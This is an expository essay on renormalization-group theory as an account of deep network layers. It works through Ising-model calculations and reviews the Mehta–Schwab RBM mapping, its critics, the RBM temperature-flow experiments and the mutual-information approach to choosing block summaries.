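# Renormalization-group coarse-graining as an account of what deep networks keep at each layer

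## Renormalization, mutual information and network layers: the basics

The renormalization group (RG) is a method from statistical physics for describing a system of many interacting parts at coarser and coarser scales. Each step replaces the current variables with fewer summary variables and determines how those interact. Most of the microscopic detail drops out, leaving a few quantities that control the large-scale behaviour. A deep neural network also works in steps, its layers, and the usual informal account of them is similar. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) retells a version in which the network receives a photograph of a cat, early layers pick out edges, middle layers assemble the texture of fur, later layers assemble ears and tails, and the last layer gives a probability that the picture shows a cat.

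RG discards detail scale by scale, and if a deep network does something similar layer by layer, RG theory might predict what the network keeps. Physicists have pursued this idea since Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, argued that one family of networks carries out RG steps. Researchers have since become more cautious. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to use RG ideas to build tools for inspecting networks, but they do not claim that modern networks are renormalizable in field theorists' strict sense. Judging the idea requires some physics, a little information theory and a rough picture of what a layer computes.

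### Spins, temperature and correlation length

The standard example in this subject is the Ising model, a simplified magnet that Wilhelm Lenz introduced in 1920 and his student Ernst Ising analysed in 1925. Each site i of a lattice carries a spin sᵢ, which is either +1 or −1. Neighbouring spins have lower energy when they agree. At a given temperature, the probability of a whole configuration of spins follows the Boltzmann distribution,

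P(s) = (1/Z) exp(K Σ sᵢsⱼ),

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbours and Z, the partition function, is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The coupling K is the interaction strength divided by the temperature. A cold magnet has a large K and mostly aligned spins; a hot one has a small K and spins that point almost at random.

Iron stops being a permanent magnet at about 770 degrees Celsius, and physicists wanted a model with a similarly sharp change. The correlation between two spins a distance r apart shows most clearly what happens near such a change. Above the critical temperature, it falls off roughly as e^(−r/ξ), where ξ is the correlation length, the distance over which spins remain noticeably correlated. At the critical temperature, ξ becomes infinite and the correlation instead falls as a power of r (Holovatch 2018, *Introduction to renormalization*). A power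 law has no characteristic length, so doubling the distance weakens the correlation by the same factor whether the spins start ten sites apart or ten thousand. This is why critical points need a method that handles all scales at once.

### The renormalization step

The basic step, which Leo Kadanoff proposed in 1966, is to divide the lattice into blocks, say of 3 × 3 sites, and give each block a single spin that stands for all nine. One way to choose that spin is majority rule, which gives it the sign of most of the spins in the block. The probability of a pattern of block spins is the total probability of all the configurations of the original spins that produce it, and the logarithm of that probability serves as a new energy function for the blocks.

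That is coarse-graining, which is half of an RG step; the other half is rescaling. The block spins are three times as far apart as the old spins, so we measure distance in units of the new spacing, which makes the lattice look like the original. The old and new systems then differ only in their couplings. Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics*, a review that Kadanoff co-wrote, express the whole step as a map K′ = R(K), where K is the full list of couplings. Repeating the map traces a path through the space of possible couplings, called the RG flow. A fixed point is a set of couplings K* that the map leaves unchanged, so that K* = R(K*).

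Regrouping spins does not change the physical distance over which they are correlated, but it does change that distance as measured in lattice units. If each step enlarges the lattice spacing by a factor b, the correlation length ξ in lattice units becomes ξ/b. A fixed point is unchanged by the step, so ξ must equal ξ/b, which is possible only if ξ is zero or infinite. Fixed points therefore describe either systems with no correlations beyond a single site (or with only the trivial order of a fully aligned magnet) or systems with correlations at every scale.

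The renormalization group is not a group in the mathematical sense, because its steps have no inverse. Roberts and Yaida point out that summing variables out of a joint distribution deletes information, and that two different starting distributions can yield the same distribution.

### The chain, worked through

In one dimension the whole calculation fits on a page. It uses decimation, a cruder form of coarse-graining that keeps every second spin and sums over the rest. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course in quantum mechanics, asks whether the result of this partial sum is itself an Ising model, with a different coupling and spacing.

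Take three spins in a row, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The middle one interacts only with its two neighbours, so summing over s₂ = ±1 affects just two factors and gives

e^(K(s₁+s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁+s₃)).

When s₁ and s₃ agree, this equals 2 cosh 2K. When they disagree, it equals 2. An Ising interaction between s₁ and s₃, with a constant in front, also takes one value for agreement and another for disagreement, so the two expressions match exactly if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, show that this is the same as

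tanh K′ = tanh² K.

A derivation in *Dynamical quantum phase transitions* (2015) shows where the squared form comes from. Each factor e^(Kss′) equals cosh K (1 + ss′ tanh K). Multiplying the two factors that contain s₂ and summing over s₂ cancels every term with a single s₂ and leaves a link between s₁ and s₃ of strength tanh² K.

In the chain, the correlation between spins r sites apart is (tanh K)^r, which makes the correlation length ξ = −1/ln(tanh K). Squaring tanh K doubles its logarithm and so halves ξ. Starting from K = 1:

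| Decimations | K | tanh K | ξ, in current lattice units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.46 |

After three steps the remaining spins, eight original sites apart, hardly interact. K flows to 0, the fixed point of complete disorder, from any finite starting value. The only other fixed point is K = ∞, which means zero temperature. Singh and Singh infer that there is no phase transition because a transition needs a slope above 1, and the slope of the map is 0 at the first fixed point and 1 at the second. But the slope at infinity is a little misleading, because each decimation roughly doubles e^(−2K), a measure of distance from that point that is tiny when K is large. Perfect order is therefore unstable, and any temperature above zero eventually destroys it. The chain's critical point is at zero temperature,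 which no real magnet can reach.

### Two dimensions, relevance and universality

Ising suspected that his negative result would carry over to higher dimensions. Rudolf Peierls disagreed, and in 1936 he gave an argument for the two-dimensional lattice that Duminil-Copin (2022) reconstructs in *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice*. Flipping a patch of spins in an aligned plane creates a boundary, and a boundary of length k makes the configuration less likely by a factor of e^(−2Kk). The number of possible boundaries of length k grows no faster than about 4^k, so for large enough K the drop in likelihood outpaces this growth and order survives. In the chain, a flipped stretch has two ends however long it is, so the drop in likelihood doesn't increase with its length.

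The square lattice therefore has a phase transition at a finite coupling, K = ½ ln(1+√2) ≈ 0.4407. Slightly below that value, the correlation length is large but finite, each RG step reduces it, and the flow ends in disorder. Slightly above it, the flow ends in complete alignment. Exactly at the critical coupling, the correlation length is infinite and stays infinite, and under a suitable block-spin map the flow approaches a third fixed point that the chain lacks. This critical fixed point is unstable because a small error in the temperature grows with every step and moves the system away from it.

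Decimation is less tidy in two dimensions than on the chain. Decimating the square lattice creates interactions between second neighbours, and repeating it creates more and more kinds of interaction, which *Conformal invariance in two-dimensional percolation* describes as a problem of closure. *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce* notes that endless decimation also does not lead to a critical fixed point. This is because the spin correlation at criticality in two dimensions falls as r^(−1/4), so keeping every second spin along each axis weakens the correlation between new neighbours to about 84% of its old value. The surviving spins are still ±1, and nothing in the procedure makes up the loss. Block spins that summarise all the spins in the block avoid this problem. A poorly chosen coarse-graining can therefore miss the physics it was meant to reveal.

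Near the critical fixed point, a small perturbation can grow or shrink with each coarse-graining step. Each perturbation corresponds to an operator, which here means a quantity built from spins close to one point, such as a single spin or the product of two neighbours. At the fixed point, an operator's correlations fall with distance r as r^(−2x), where x is its scaling dimension. Efrati and colleagues show that in d dimensions, a step that enlarges the spacing by a factor of b multiplies the corresponding perturbation by b^(d−x). The operator is called relevant if x is below d, so that the perturbation grows, irrelevant if x is above d, so that it shrinks, and marginal if x equals d.

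For the two-dimensional Ising model, the exponents that Holovatch lists imply x = 1/8 for the spin and x = 1 for the energy. With b = 2, a weak magnetic field therefore grows by a factor of about 3.7 per step, and a small deviation from the critical temperature grows by a factor of 2. Changes to the microscopic interactions that preserve the symmetry, such as a weak extra coupling between second neighbours, shift the critical temperature but don't change the behaviour at the transition once the temperature is adjusted to the new critical value.

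Irrelevance in this sense explains universality, in which very different materials behave identically near their critical points. Holovatch gives the example of magnets such as iron fluoride, whose spins point along a single axis, and simple fluids such as xenon and carbon dioxide. The magnetization of the magnets and the density difference between liquid and gas in the fluids both vanish as a power of the distance from the critical temperature, with the same exponent of about 0.326. The materials' microscopic differences shrink under the flow, and they all approach the same fixed point.

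Relevance in RG is a property of a flow near a fixed point, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Mehta and Schwab caution that when a network learns to classify, the task determines what counts as relevant. For example, whiskers are relevant when the task is to detect cats, whatever their scaling dimension.

### Entropy and mutual information

To compare what an RG step keeps with what a layer keeps, researchers need a measure that applies to both. The usual one starts from entropy, S(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), the average number of bits one gains by learning the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The mutual information between two variables is

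I(X;Y) = S(X) + S(Y) − S(X,Y),

the number of bits that knowing one tells about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are independent.

Two Ising spins coupled with K = 1 agree with probability e/(e + e⁻¹), about 0.88. Each spin is +1 half the time, so it has 1 bit of entropy, while the pair together has 1.53 bits. The mutual information is the sum of the two separate entropies minus the entropy of the pair, 2 − 1.53 = 0.47 bits, so seeing one spin removes a little under half of the uncertainty about the other. In a chain of spins with this coupling, the mutual information falls to 0.26 bits for spins two sites apart and 0.08 bits for spins four sites apart.

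This decline illustrates the data-processing inequality. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, as happens when someone computes Z from Y, with or without added randomness. Then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing cannot add information. Once Y is known, Z provides no further information about X, so Y and Z together carry exactly as much information about X as Y does alone. They must also carry at least as much as Z alone, so Z carries no more than Y. In the chain, s₃ depends on s₁ only through s₂, so it cannot carry more information about s₁ than s₂ does.

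For block spins, the inequality means that a block's summary can't contain more information about a distant region than the whole block does. How much less it contains depends on the summary, and some researchers choose the summary that loses the least. Similarly, if each layer of a network receives only the previous layer's output, no layer can contain more information about the correct label than the raw input does. A useful layer must instead put the information into a form that later layers can use. The inequality also allows a layer to lose nothing, as a reversible layer does, so we have to measure real layers to find out whether they discard detail.

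The entropy of the continuous numbers inside a network depends on their units, so switching from inches to metres, for example, shifts its value. Roberts and Yaida show that mutual information stays the same because these shifts cancel.

### What a layer computes

A plain feedforward layer takes a list of numbers sⱼ and computes, for each of its units i,

zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ sⱼ.

It then passes every zᵢ through a fixed nonlinear function, such as the popular ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights W and biases b start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's final output fits a set of examples. Every unit receives input from every unit below, so the layer's structure doesn't encode which inputs are neighbours. If we shuffle the pixels of all the images in the same way and shuffle the first layer's weights to match, the network computes the same output as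 before.

A convolutional layer does have such a notion. Its units form a grid, each takes input only from a small window of the grid below, and all share the same weights. Roberts and Yaida describe it as an ordinary layer with most weights set to zero and the others tied together. Many image networks also thin out the grid every few layers, for instance by keeping one number for each 2 × 2 patch, which brings them closest to Kadanoff's blocks.

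A layer with a residual connection computes F(x) from its input x and outputs x + F(x). Engineers introduced these connections to make very deep networks trainable. The connections also pass the input to later layers largely intact, and information is lost only where different inputs give the same sum.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, work on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own vector of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds to each vector a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A small feedforward network then updates each position separately. Both updates use residual connections. Attention can link the first word of a page to the last in a single layer. A lattice of block spins gets sparser with every step, but a standard transformer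 has as many positions at the top as at the bottom, so any coarse-graining has to happen inside the vectors.

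## Is a network layer a coarse-graining step?

The 2014 proposal concerned stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM is a two-layer probabilistic network whose only connections run between visible and hidden units. Such stacks were a standard way to build deep networks in the late 2000s, and an RBM is a kind of spin system, with an energy and a Boltzmann distribution. A year before the proposal, Cédric Bény's *Deep learning and the renormalization group* (2013) had compared depth in a network to scale in RG, and had turned the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA), a numerical RG method from quantum physics, into a learning algorithm. Mehta and Schwab instead argued that a learning method already in use was carrying out RG.

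### The mapping

A configuration v of N spins has probability P(v) = e^(−H(v))/Z. The Hamiltonian H is the energy divided by the temperature, so for the Ising model it is −K times the sum of products of neighbouring spins. The free energy is F = −log Z.

Because coarse-graining in two dimensions keeps creating new kinds of coupling, Kadanoff and his collaborators developed an approximate scheme in the 1970s, variational RG. It introduces M new spins h, fewer than N, and a function T(v,h) with adjustable parameters that ties the new spins to the old ones. Summing over the old spins defines a Hamiltonian for the new ones:

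e^(−H_RG(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v)).

T plays the part of the blocking rule. For majority rule, e^T equals 1 when every new spin has the sign of most spins in its block, and 0 otherwise. Introducing the new spins should not disturb the statistics of the old ones, and it doesn't if

Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v.

This is the trace condition. It makes e^T the conditional probability of the new spins given the old ones and makes the free energies of the two systems equal. In general, no choice of parameters satisfies it exactly, so in Mehta and Schwab's description of the scheme, one picks the parameters that bring the two free energies as close as possible.

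An RBM also has visible units v and hidden units h, and an energy

E(v,h) = Σ bⱼhⱼ + Σ vᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ + Σ cᵢvᵢ.

The probability of a joint configuration is proportional to e^(−E). Summing this probability over h gives the model's distribution p(v) for the visible units, and summing over v gives its distribution for the hidden units. Training adjusts b, w and c to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(v) log(P(v)/p(v)), which is zero only when p(v) matches the data distribution P(v). To build a deep network, one trains an RBM, then trains a second RBM on the states of the first one's hidden units, and so on.

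Mehta and Schwab connect the two schemes by setting

T(v,h) = −E(v,h) + H(v).

Inserting this into the definition of H_RG cancels H(v) and leaves e^(−H_RG(h)) = Σ_v e^(−E(v,h)). The right-hand side is, up to normalization, the RBM's probability for its hidden units, so the block spins and the hidden units have the same Hamiltonian. With this T and a suitable constant in E, the trace condition holds exactly when the RBM reproduces the data distribution. The RG transformation is then exact, and T is the logarithm of the probability of h given v.

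### What the identity leaves open

The algebra is correct, but the equation that links the two schemes, T = −E + H, is a definition of T. With T defined this way, the two hidden Hamiltonians agree for any data Hamiltonian H and any energy E. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that the correspondence does not rely on the form of E and holds for any Boltzmann machine.

The trace condition can hold even when the hidden units carry no information about the data. A Boltzmann machine whose visible units interact exactly as the Ising spins do, and whose hidden units have no connections, reproduces the data perfectly, so the KL divergence is zero and the condition holds. But the hidden units are random, so the "coarse-grained" description contains nothing about the magnet. An RBM can't take this form because its visible units don't interact directly, and every correlation among them has to pass through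 the hidden layer. That restriction forces the hidden units to carry information, but it comes from the architecture rather than the mapping.

*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) also constructs examples that satisfy the 2014 equations but neither perform an RG flow nor arise from an RBM. It concludes that the argument shows only that aspects of RBM learning are consistent with the structure of an RG transformation. By contrast, the review *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020) presents the mapping as a very rigorous framework for explaining how deep networks learn from data.

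The two schemes also have different objectives, as Mehta and Schwab acknowledge. Variational RG minimizes the difference between two free energies, while RBM training minimizes the KL divergence between two distributions. Adding a constant to the RBM's energy E changes its free energy but not any probability, so the right constant would match an untrained RBM's free energy to a magnet's without changing the KL divergence.

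Mehta and Schwab's one-dimensional example shows that a network can reproduce the RG flow exactly and still fit the data badly. They construct by hand a network that performs decimation on the Ising chain. Each hidden spin couples with strength K to two visible spins, so that hidden spins alternate with half of the visible spins along a zigzag chain. Summing over those visible spins leaves the hidden ones with the correct new coupling, and further layers repeat the step. But the other half of the visible spins have no connections, so the network models them as independent coin flips. Mehta and Schwab point out this shortcoming. For K = 1, the resulting KL divergence is about a third of a bit per visible spin. Training the network to fit the data would move it away from decimation.

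Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017) made two arguments against the mapping in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* One was a counterexample to the idea that equal free energies imply equal distributions. A single spin can illustrate it. With no field, the spin is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Z = 2. If we add an unconnected hidden spin and give each of the four joint configurations the weight e^v/(2 cosh 1), where v is the value of the visible spin, the weights also sum to 2. The free energy is therefore unchanged, but the visible spin is now +1 with probability 0.88.

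Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*, had already replied to an earlier version by Lin and Tegmark alone. They agreed that preserving the free energy is not enough, because physical quantities such as the magnetization are derivatives of the free energy, and matching its value does not guarantee accurate derivatives. They noted that Kadanoff's group had warned of this in the 1970s. They said their mapping rests on the stricter trace condition, which the counterexample violates. In the one-spin case, the sum that should equal 1 is 1.76 when the visible spin is +1 and 0.24 when it is −1. They also conceded that a misprint in the 2014 paper, which presented the two conditions as equivalent, may have caused the confusion.

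The reply succeeds against the counterexample, but it doesn't make the mapping more informative, because any rule for drawing h from v, including the coin flips above, satisfies the trace condition.

### Relevant to what?

Lin and colleagues' other objection is that RG keeps large-scale quantities because physicists have decided in advance to predict large-scale behaviour. Suppose we have the positions and momenta of some 10²³ particles in a liquid and want to know whether touching it will burn a finger. The temperature is then a nearly sufficient summary, meaning that it retains almost all the information relevant to the answer. A different question about the same particles would need a different summary. They therefore class renormalization as a kind of supervised learning, in which someone specifies the target, and say it has little to do with unsupervised pattern-finding.

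They illustrate this with a simplified model of images, a random field φ over the plane with the Hamiltonian

H = ∫ [y₀φ² + y₁(∇φ)² + y₂(∇²φ)² + …] d²r.

The parameters y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on determine the texture, with later ones controlling finer detail. Replacing each b × b block of pixels with its average multiplies yᵢ by b^(2−2i). With b = 2, each step multiplies y₀ by four, leaves y₁ unchanged and divides y₂ by four, so after three steps y₂ is 1/64 of its original value. Lin and colleagues call y₀ and y₁ relevant, although y₁ is strictly marginal. A network can safely use the blocked image to distinguish textures that differ in y₀, but blocking removes the information it would need to distinguish textures that differ only in y₂.

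Schwab and Mehta's reply does not address this objection; they say they will not comment on the paper's other claims about RG and neural networks. Their 2014 paper partly answers it, because it covers only unsupervised training. But an unsupervised objective also affects what a network keeps. The KL divergence rewards an RBM for capturing predictable structure at any distance, and much of that structure in a spin configuration lies between neighbours. RG is meant to remove this short-range structure. An RBM with few hidden units may still keep the large-scale variables, but its objective does not require it to. Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel found in 2018 that, for dimers on a lattice, RBMs trained this way can miss the variables RG needs.

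Lin and colleagues allow one exception, MERA, the method from which Bény started. Fitting a MERA to a quantum state is an unsupervised problem whose solution does generate an RG flow. They attribute this to the MERA network's special structure, which a generic model lacks. Because its RG structure is built in, Bény's proposal is less open to their objection than the RBM mapping is. For other networks, Lin and colleagues call the choice of name "a matter of semantics" and raise the empirical question of whether ideas such as fixed points yield concrete insight into learning algorithms.

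### A trained stack on the two-dimensional magnet

Mehta and Schwab ran the first experiment themselves. They simulated an Ising model on a 40 × 40 lattice at coupling K = 0.408, slightly on the disordered side of the transition, and trained a stack of RBMs on the configurations (20,000 according to the main text, 40,000 according to the appendix). The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, so each layer after the first had a quarter as many units as the one below, as in 2 × 2 blocking. Any hidden unit could connect to any unit in the layer below.

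Mehta and Schwab found each hidden unit's effective receptive field, meaning the spins on the original lattice that it depended on, by multiplying together the weight matrices of the layers below it. The fields were local patches, roughly equal in size within a layer and larger in each successive layer. The 25 top units, a 64-fold compression, were enough to reconstruct the broad features of individual configurations. They concluded that the network was organizing itself to carry out block-spin renormalization.

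This reading is complicated by the L1 penalty that Mehta and Schwab added in training, which is proportional to the absolute size of the weights and drives many of them to zero. They chose its strength to prevent all-to-all couplings between layers, so part of the block structure comes from that choice. However, the penalty limits how many spins a unit can use, regardless of where they are on the lattice, so a unit could have used a few scattered spins. That the units connected to neighbouring spins instead is a real result. The likely explanation is that neighbouring spins are strongly correlated, so a unit with few connections captures the most information by connecting to a cluster. Other methods that group correlated variables would probably find similar patches.

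The growth of the patches with depth is weaker evidence, because almost any stack of local connections produces it, whether or not the stack preserves the large-scale physics. A unit in the second hidden layer combines several first-layer patches, so its receptive field is normally larger than each of them.

A more demanding test would examine the statistics of the hidden units. At K = 0.408, the exact solution of the Ising model gives a correlation length of about 7.5 lattice spacings. Three blocking steps should reduce it to about 3.7, 1.9 and 0.9 spacings of the successive lattices, and the couplings between hidden spins should weaken accordingly. In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) similarly criticize Mehta and Schwab for inferring the similarity from local structure without showing that the trained weights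 generate an RG flow.

Iso and colleagues trained RBMs without the penalty on 10 × 10 lattices and examined the matrix WWᵀ, whose entries measure how similarly two visible spins connect to the hidden layer. With 16 hidden units, the entries for nearby spins were large, as expected if the units respond to patches. With 400 hidden units, more than the number of spins, the matrix was close to diagonal and showed little sign of which spins were neighbours. So having few hidden units can also produce local structure, and an RBM with more than it needs is less likely to develop it.

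### Where repeated reconstructions lead

To observe an actual flow, Iso and colleagues simulated 1,000 configurations of the 10 × 10 Ising model at each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. (Temperature is 1/K, so the critical value is about 2.27.) They trained RBMs with between 16 and 400 hidden units on all 25,000 configurations together. They then fed a new configuration into a trained RBM, sampled the hidden units, used those to sample a new visible configuration, and repeated the cycle up to 1,000 times.

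To track the temperature along the way, they trained a second network as a "thermometer" that took in 100 spins and gave a probability for each of the 25 temperatures. They trained it on the same Ising configurations as the RBM, with each configuration labelled by its temperature.

Reconstruction moved configurations toward the critical temperature, whereas RG would move them away from it. The measured temperature reached the critical value within several cycles when it started at 0, and in about 50 when it started at 6. Configurations that started at 2.25 stayed there. Iso and colleagues still found this flow toward the critical temperature after removing the two temperatures nearest the transition from the training data. They conjectured that critical configurations attract the flow because they contain clusters of every size, and so combine the features of all the temperatures the RBM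 has seen.

The result also depended on the size of the hidden layer. With up to 100 hidden units, which matched the number of spins, the flow stopped at the critical temperature. With 225 hidden units, it reached the critical temperature after about ten cycles and then continued towards high temperatures. Iso and colleagues attribute this to the larger networks learning too much noise.

The opposite direction is less surprising given what a cycle does. It begins and ends with 100 spins, so it neither removes variables nor changes the unit of length. Going back and forth between the layers is the standard way to draw samples from an RBM, and a long enough chain stops depending on its starting point and settles into the RBM's own distribution. Sampling theory therefore predicts convergence to a common end state. The critical temperature reading at the end still needs explaining, since a perfect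 model of the mixed training data would produce the whole range of temperatures.

Funai and Giataganas (2018), in *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning*, added a magnetic field to separate the critical point from other explanations of where the flows end. They trained RBMs on configurations at 20 temperatures and 10 field strengths, and used a thermometer that estimated both quantities. In a non-zero field the two-dimensional model has no phase transition and its only RG fixed points are non-critical, but the flows did not go to those points. With 9 or 16 hidden units, they ended near the temperature at which the specific heat, the rate at which energy rises with temperature, is greatest for the given field. At zero field that maximum coincides with the critical point, which would explain the earlier result without RG. With 25 or more hidden units, the flows went to high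 temperatures instead. An RG fixed point is a property of the magnet and the blocking rule, so this sensitivity to network size is also evidence against the RG interpretation.

Funai and Giataganas recovered one critical exponent, the one for the magnetization, whose exact value in two dimensions is 0.125. They generated 400,000 configurations using an RBM with 81 hidden units, sorted them by temperature and fitted an exponent of 0.126. However, the thermometer they used for sorting had learned from simulated configurations how magnetized a magnet is at each temperature, so some of the agreement may come from its training.

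Veiga and Vicente (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models*, tested the thermometer directly. After reproducing the original result on 10 × 10 and 100 × 100 lattices, they trained RBMs on data that lacked the information supposedly responsible for that result. One set came from the mean-field approximation, in which each spin responds only to the average of the others. These data lack the correct neighbour correlations, and their transition is at temperature 4. Another set contained only perfectly ordered and perfectly random configurations, which contain no information about the lattice, not even its dimension. Finally, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, redrawn at every step from a bell curve fitted to the weights of a trained RBM. All of these flows ended at a reading of about 2.27.

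| What the RBM learned from | Who ran it | Final reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ising model, temperatures 0 to 6 | Iso and colleagues | about 2.27 |
| Ising model, without 2.25 and 2.5 | Iso and colleagues | about 2.27 |
| Ising model, 4 to 6 only | Iso and colleagues | high temperature |
| Ising model, 0 only | Iso and colleagues | towards 0 |
| Mean-field data | Veiga and Vicente | about 2.27 |
| Only ordered and random configurations | Veiga and Vicente | about 2.27 |
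| Random weights, redrawn at each step | Veiga and Vicente | about 2.27 |

The magnetization explains the pattern. With Ising training data, the flows settled at a magnetization of about 0.65 on the small lattice and 0.35 on the large one; with mean-field data, they settled at 0.55. The thermometer read all of these as critical because magnetization changes so steeply near the transition that a wide range of values is compatible with the critical temperature. Any process that adds some disorder to ordered configurations and some order to random ones will end up in that range. The value of 2.27 therefore came from the thermometer, since the RBM had learned only that there are two phases.

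Veiga and Vicente also looked for signs of the transition in the weights. On the 10 × 10 lattice, the singular values of the weight matrix distinguished RBMs whose flows went to the critical reading from the others, but this distinction disappeared on the 100 × 100 lattice, so it was an effect of small size. This weakens another argument from Iso and colleagues, who had taken the smooth spectrum of WWᵀ on the small lattice as a sign of scale invariance. After these controls, I see little in the temperature flows that supports a link with RG.

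### Correlations at different scales

De Mello Koch and colleagues tested patterns using correlation functions, which measure how strongly spins are related at each distance, instead of a temperature, which reduces a whole configuration to one number. A pattern can have the right average magnetization but the wrong correlations. The critical Ising model suits this test because theory gives the exact powers with which its basic correlations fall with distance.

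They applied it to the patterns from repeated reconstruction. The RBM and RG patterns agreed completely on the largest scales but differed in important ways on smaller ones. The large-scale agreement matters more because of universality. But the RBM's task was to reproduce Ising configurations, and a good enough copy will have their long-range correlations whether or not the network coarse-grained anything.

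Correlations between hidden and visible units are more direct evidence, because they show what a hidden unit summarizes. In a block-spin scheme, a block spin correlates most strongly with the spins in its own block, and the correlation weakens with distance. De Mello Koch and colleagues found RG-like patterns of this kind in trained RBMs, which gives quantitative support to Mehta and Schwab's observation about receptive fields. They also compared how temperature changes from the visible to the hidden layer, and there the RBM again departed from RG. Most of their comparisons involve one layer and one RG step. An RG flow repeats the same step many times, so the agreement would have to hold over repeated steps to count as a flow.

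The correlators thus support the limited claim that hidden units in an RBM trained on a magnet can roughly summarize neighbourhoods, which is coarse-graining in the general sense. The evidence that these summaries follow the flow of the magnet's couplings is much weaker.

### From RBMs to the networks of 2026

Engineers no longer build large networks from RBMs, and current networks lack several features that made the mapping possible. An RBM assigns an energy to each joint state of two layers, which gives its hidden units a Hamiltonian to compare with H_RG. A layer in a convolutional network or a transformer computes its output from its input and has no such energy. RBM stacks also learned one layer at a time, each from the states of the layer below, whereas training now adjusts all the layers together to reduce an error at the output.

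The formal part of the mapping also extends to deterministic layers. For a layer with discrete outputs h = f(v), let e^T be 1 when h equals f(v) and 0 otherwise. The sum of e^T over h is 1 for every input, so the trace condition holds exactly. This is true whether the layer is trained, untrained or merely copies its input, so we cannot use the trace condition to determine whether a particular layer does anything like RG.

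Lin and colleagues' working definition of renormalization requires a coarse-graining operation that preserves the form of the Hamiltonian and changes only its parameters, so that the same operation can be applied again. Researchers can check whether the form is preserved for data from an Ising model, because they know the Hamiltonian, but they don't know it for photographs or text. Each layer of a trained network also usually has its own weights, so there is no single operation to repeat.

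De Mello Koch and colleagues hope that lessons from the Ising model will apply to images, since nearby pixels tend to have similar colours just as nearby spins tend to agree. They also argue that deep learning is almost certainly a form of coarse-graining because networks have more input than output neurons. An image classifier as a whole does have fewer outputs than inputs, but Mehta and Schwab themselves note that a layer often has more units than the one below it.

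The main observation of the 2014 experiment was that receptive fields were local and grew with depth. In a convolutional network, this would be uninformative, because small windows and downsampling guarantee it even before training. To test for coarse-graining there, one would have to look at what the units keep from inside those fields.

Some recent work has moved away from matching layers to RG steps. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), which cites the 2014 mapping, applies RG to universality in learning and to scaling laws, the regular fall in a network's error as its data or size grows.

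The most transferable methodological lesson from the RBM experiments is probably that a small network trained to read quantities out of a larger one can contribute knowledge that the larger network lacks. Veiga and Vicente showed this by running the same measurement on networks that could not have learned the relevant structure. Researchers also use such probes to study current networks. A claim that the layers of a transformer follow an RG flow would need the same control, using shuffled data or random weights.

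## Choosing what to keep by mutual information with distant regions

Lin and colleagues objected that physicists decide in advance to keep large-scale quantities. *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) replaces that decision with an objective that a computer can maximize, the amount of information a block's summary carries about distant parts of the system, so nobody has to specify the magnetization or any other quantity beforehand.

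### Block, buffer and environment

A block V of the lattice is surrounded by a shell, the buffer B, and the environment E lies beyond the buffer. The block's summary H (a variable here, not a Hamiltonian) usually consists of one or two ±1 spins. It depends on the block alone, through an encoder P(H|V) that gives the probability of each summary for each configuration of the block. Every blocking rule, including majority rule, is an encoder.

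Summing over the block's configurations gives the joint distribution of summary and environment,

P(H,E) = Σ_V P(H|V) P(V,E),

and the real-space mutual information (RSMI) is I(H;E), the mutual information between the two. The best encoder is the one that maximizes this quantity. It has two upper limits. I(H;E) can't exceed the entropy of H, so a single ±1 spin retains at most 1 bit, and by the data-processing inequality it can't exceed I(V;E), the information in the whole block.

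A summary that copied the block would reach the second limit without compressing anything, so the user first fixes the number and type of summary variables. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a version of the information bottleneck in which the environment is the relevance variable and the size of the summary is set in advance.

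The buffer removes short-range correlations. Suppose two noise spins, one just inside the block and one just outside, always agree with each other and interact with nothing else. Without a buffer, a summary that copies the inner spin scores a full bit, although the pair has no effect at larger distances. Adding the buffer excludes the outer spin, so the copy scores zero. Koch-Janusz and Ringel made the buffer about as wide as the block.

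### The original algorithm

Mutual information between many variables is hard to compute. Koch-Janusz and Ringel used three RBMs, only one of which does the coarse-graining.

1. Simulate the system and divide each sample into block, buffer and environment. The algorithm needs only these samples, not the Hamiltonian.
2. Train two RBMs in the usual way. One learns the distribution of block and environment together, the other the distribution of the block alone.
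3. Use a third RBM as the encoder. For a single summary spin h, P(h|V) = 1/(1 + exp(−2h Σ λᵢvᵢ)). Large, equal weights λᵢ give majority rule, and a single large weight gives decimation.
4. Estimate I(H;E) with the help of the first two RBMs, change the weights λ slightly to increase it, and repeat until it levels off.
5. Cover each sample with blocks, draw a summary for each block, and treat the resulting smaller lattice as new data. Then retrain all three networks for the next step.

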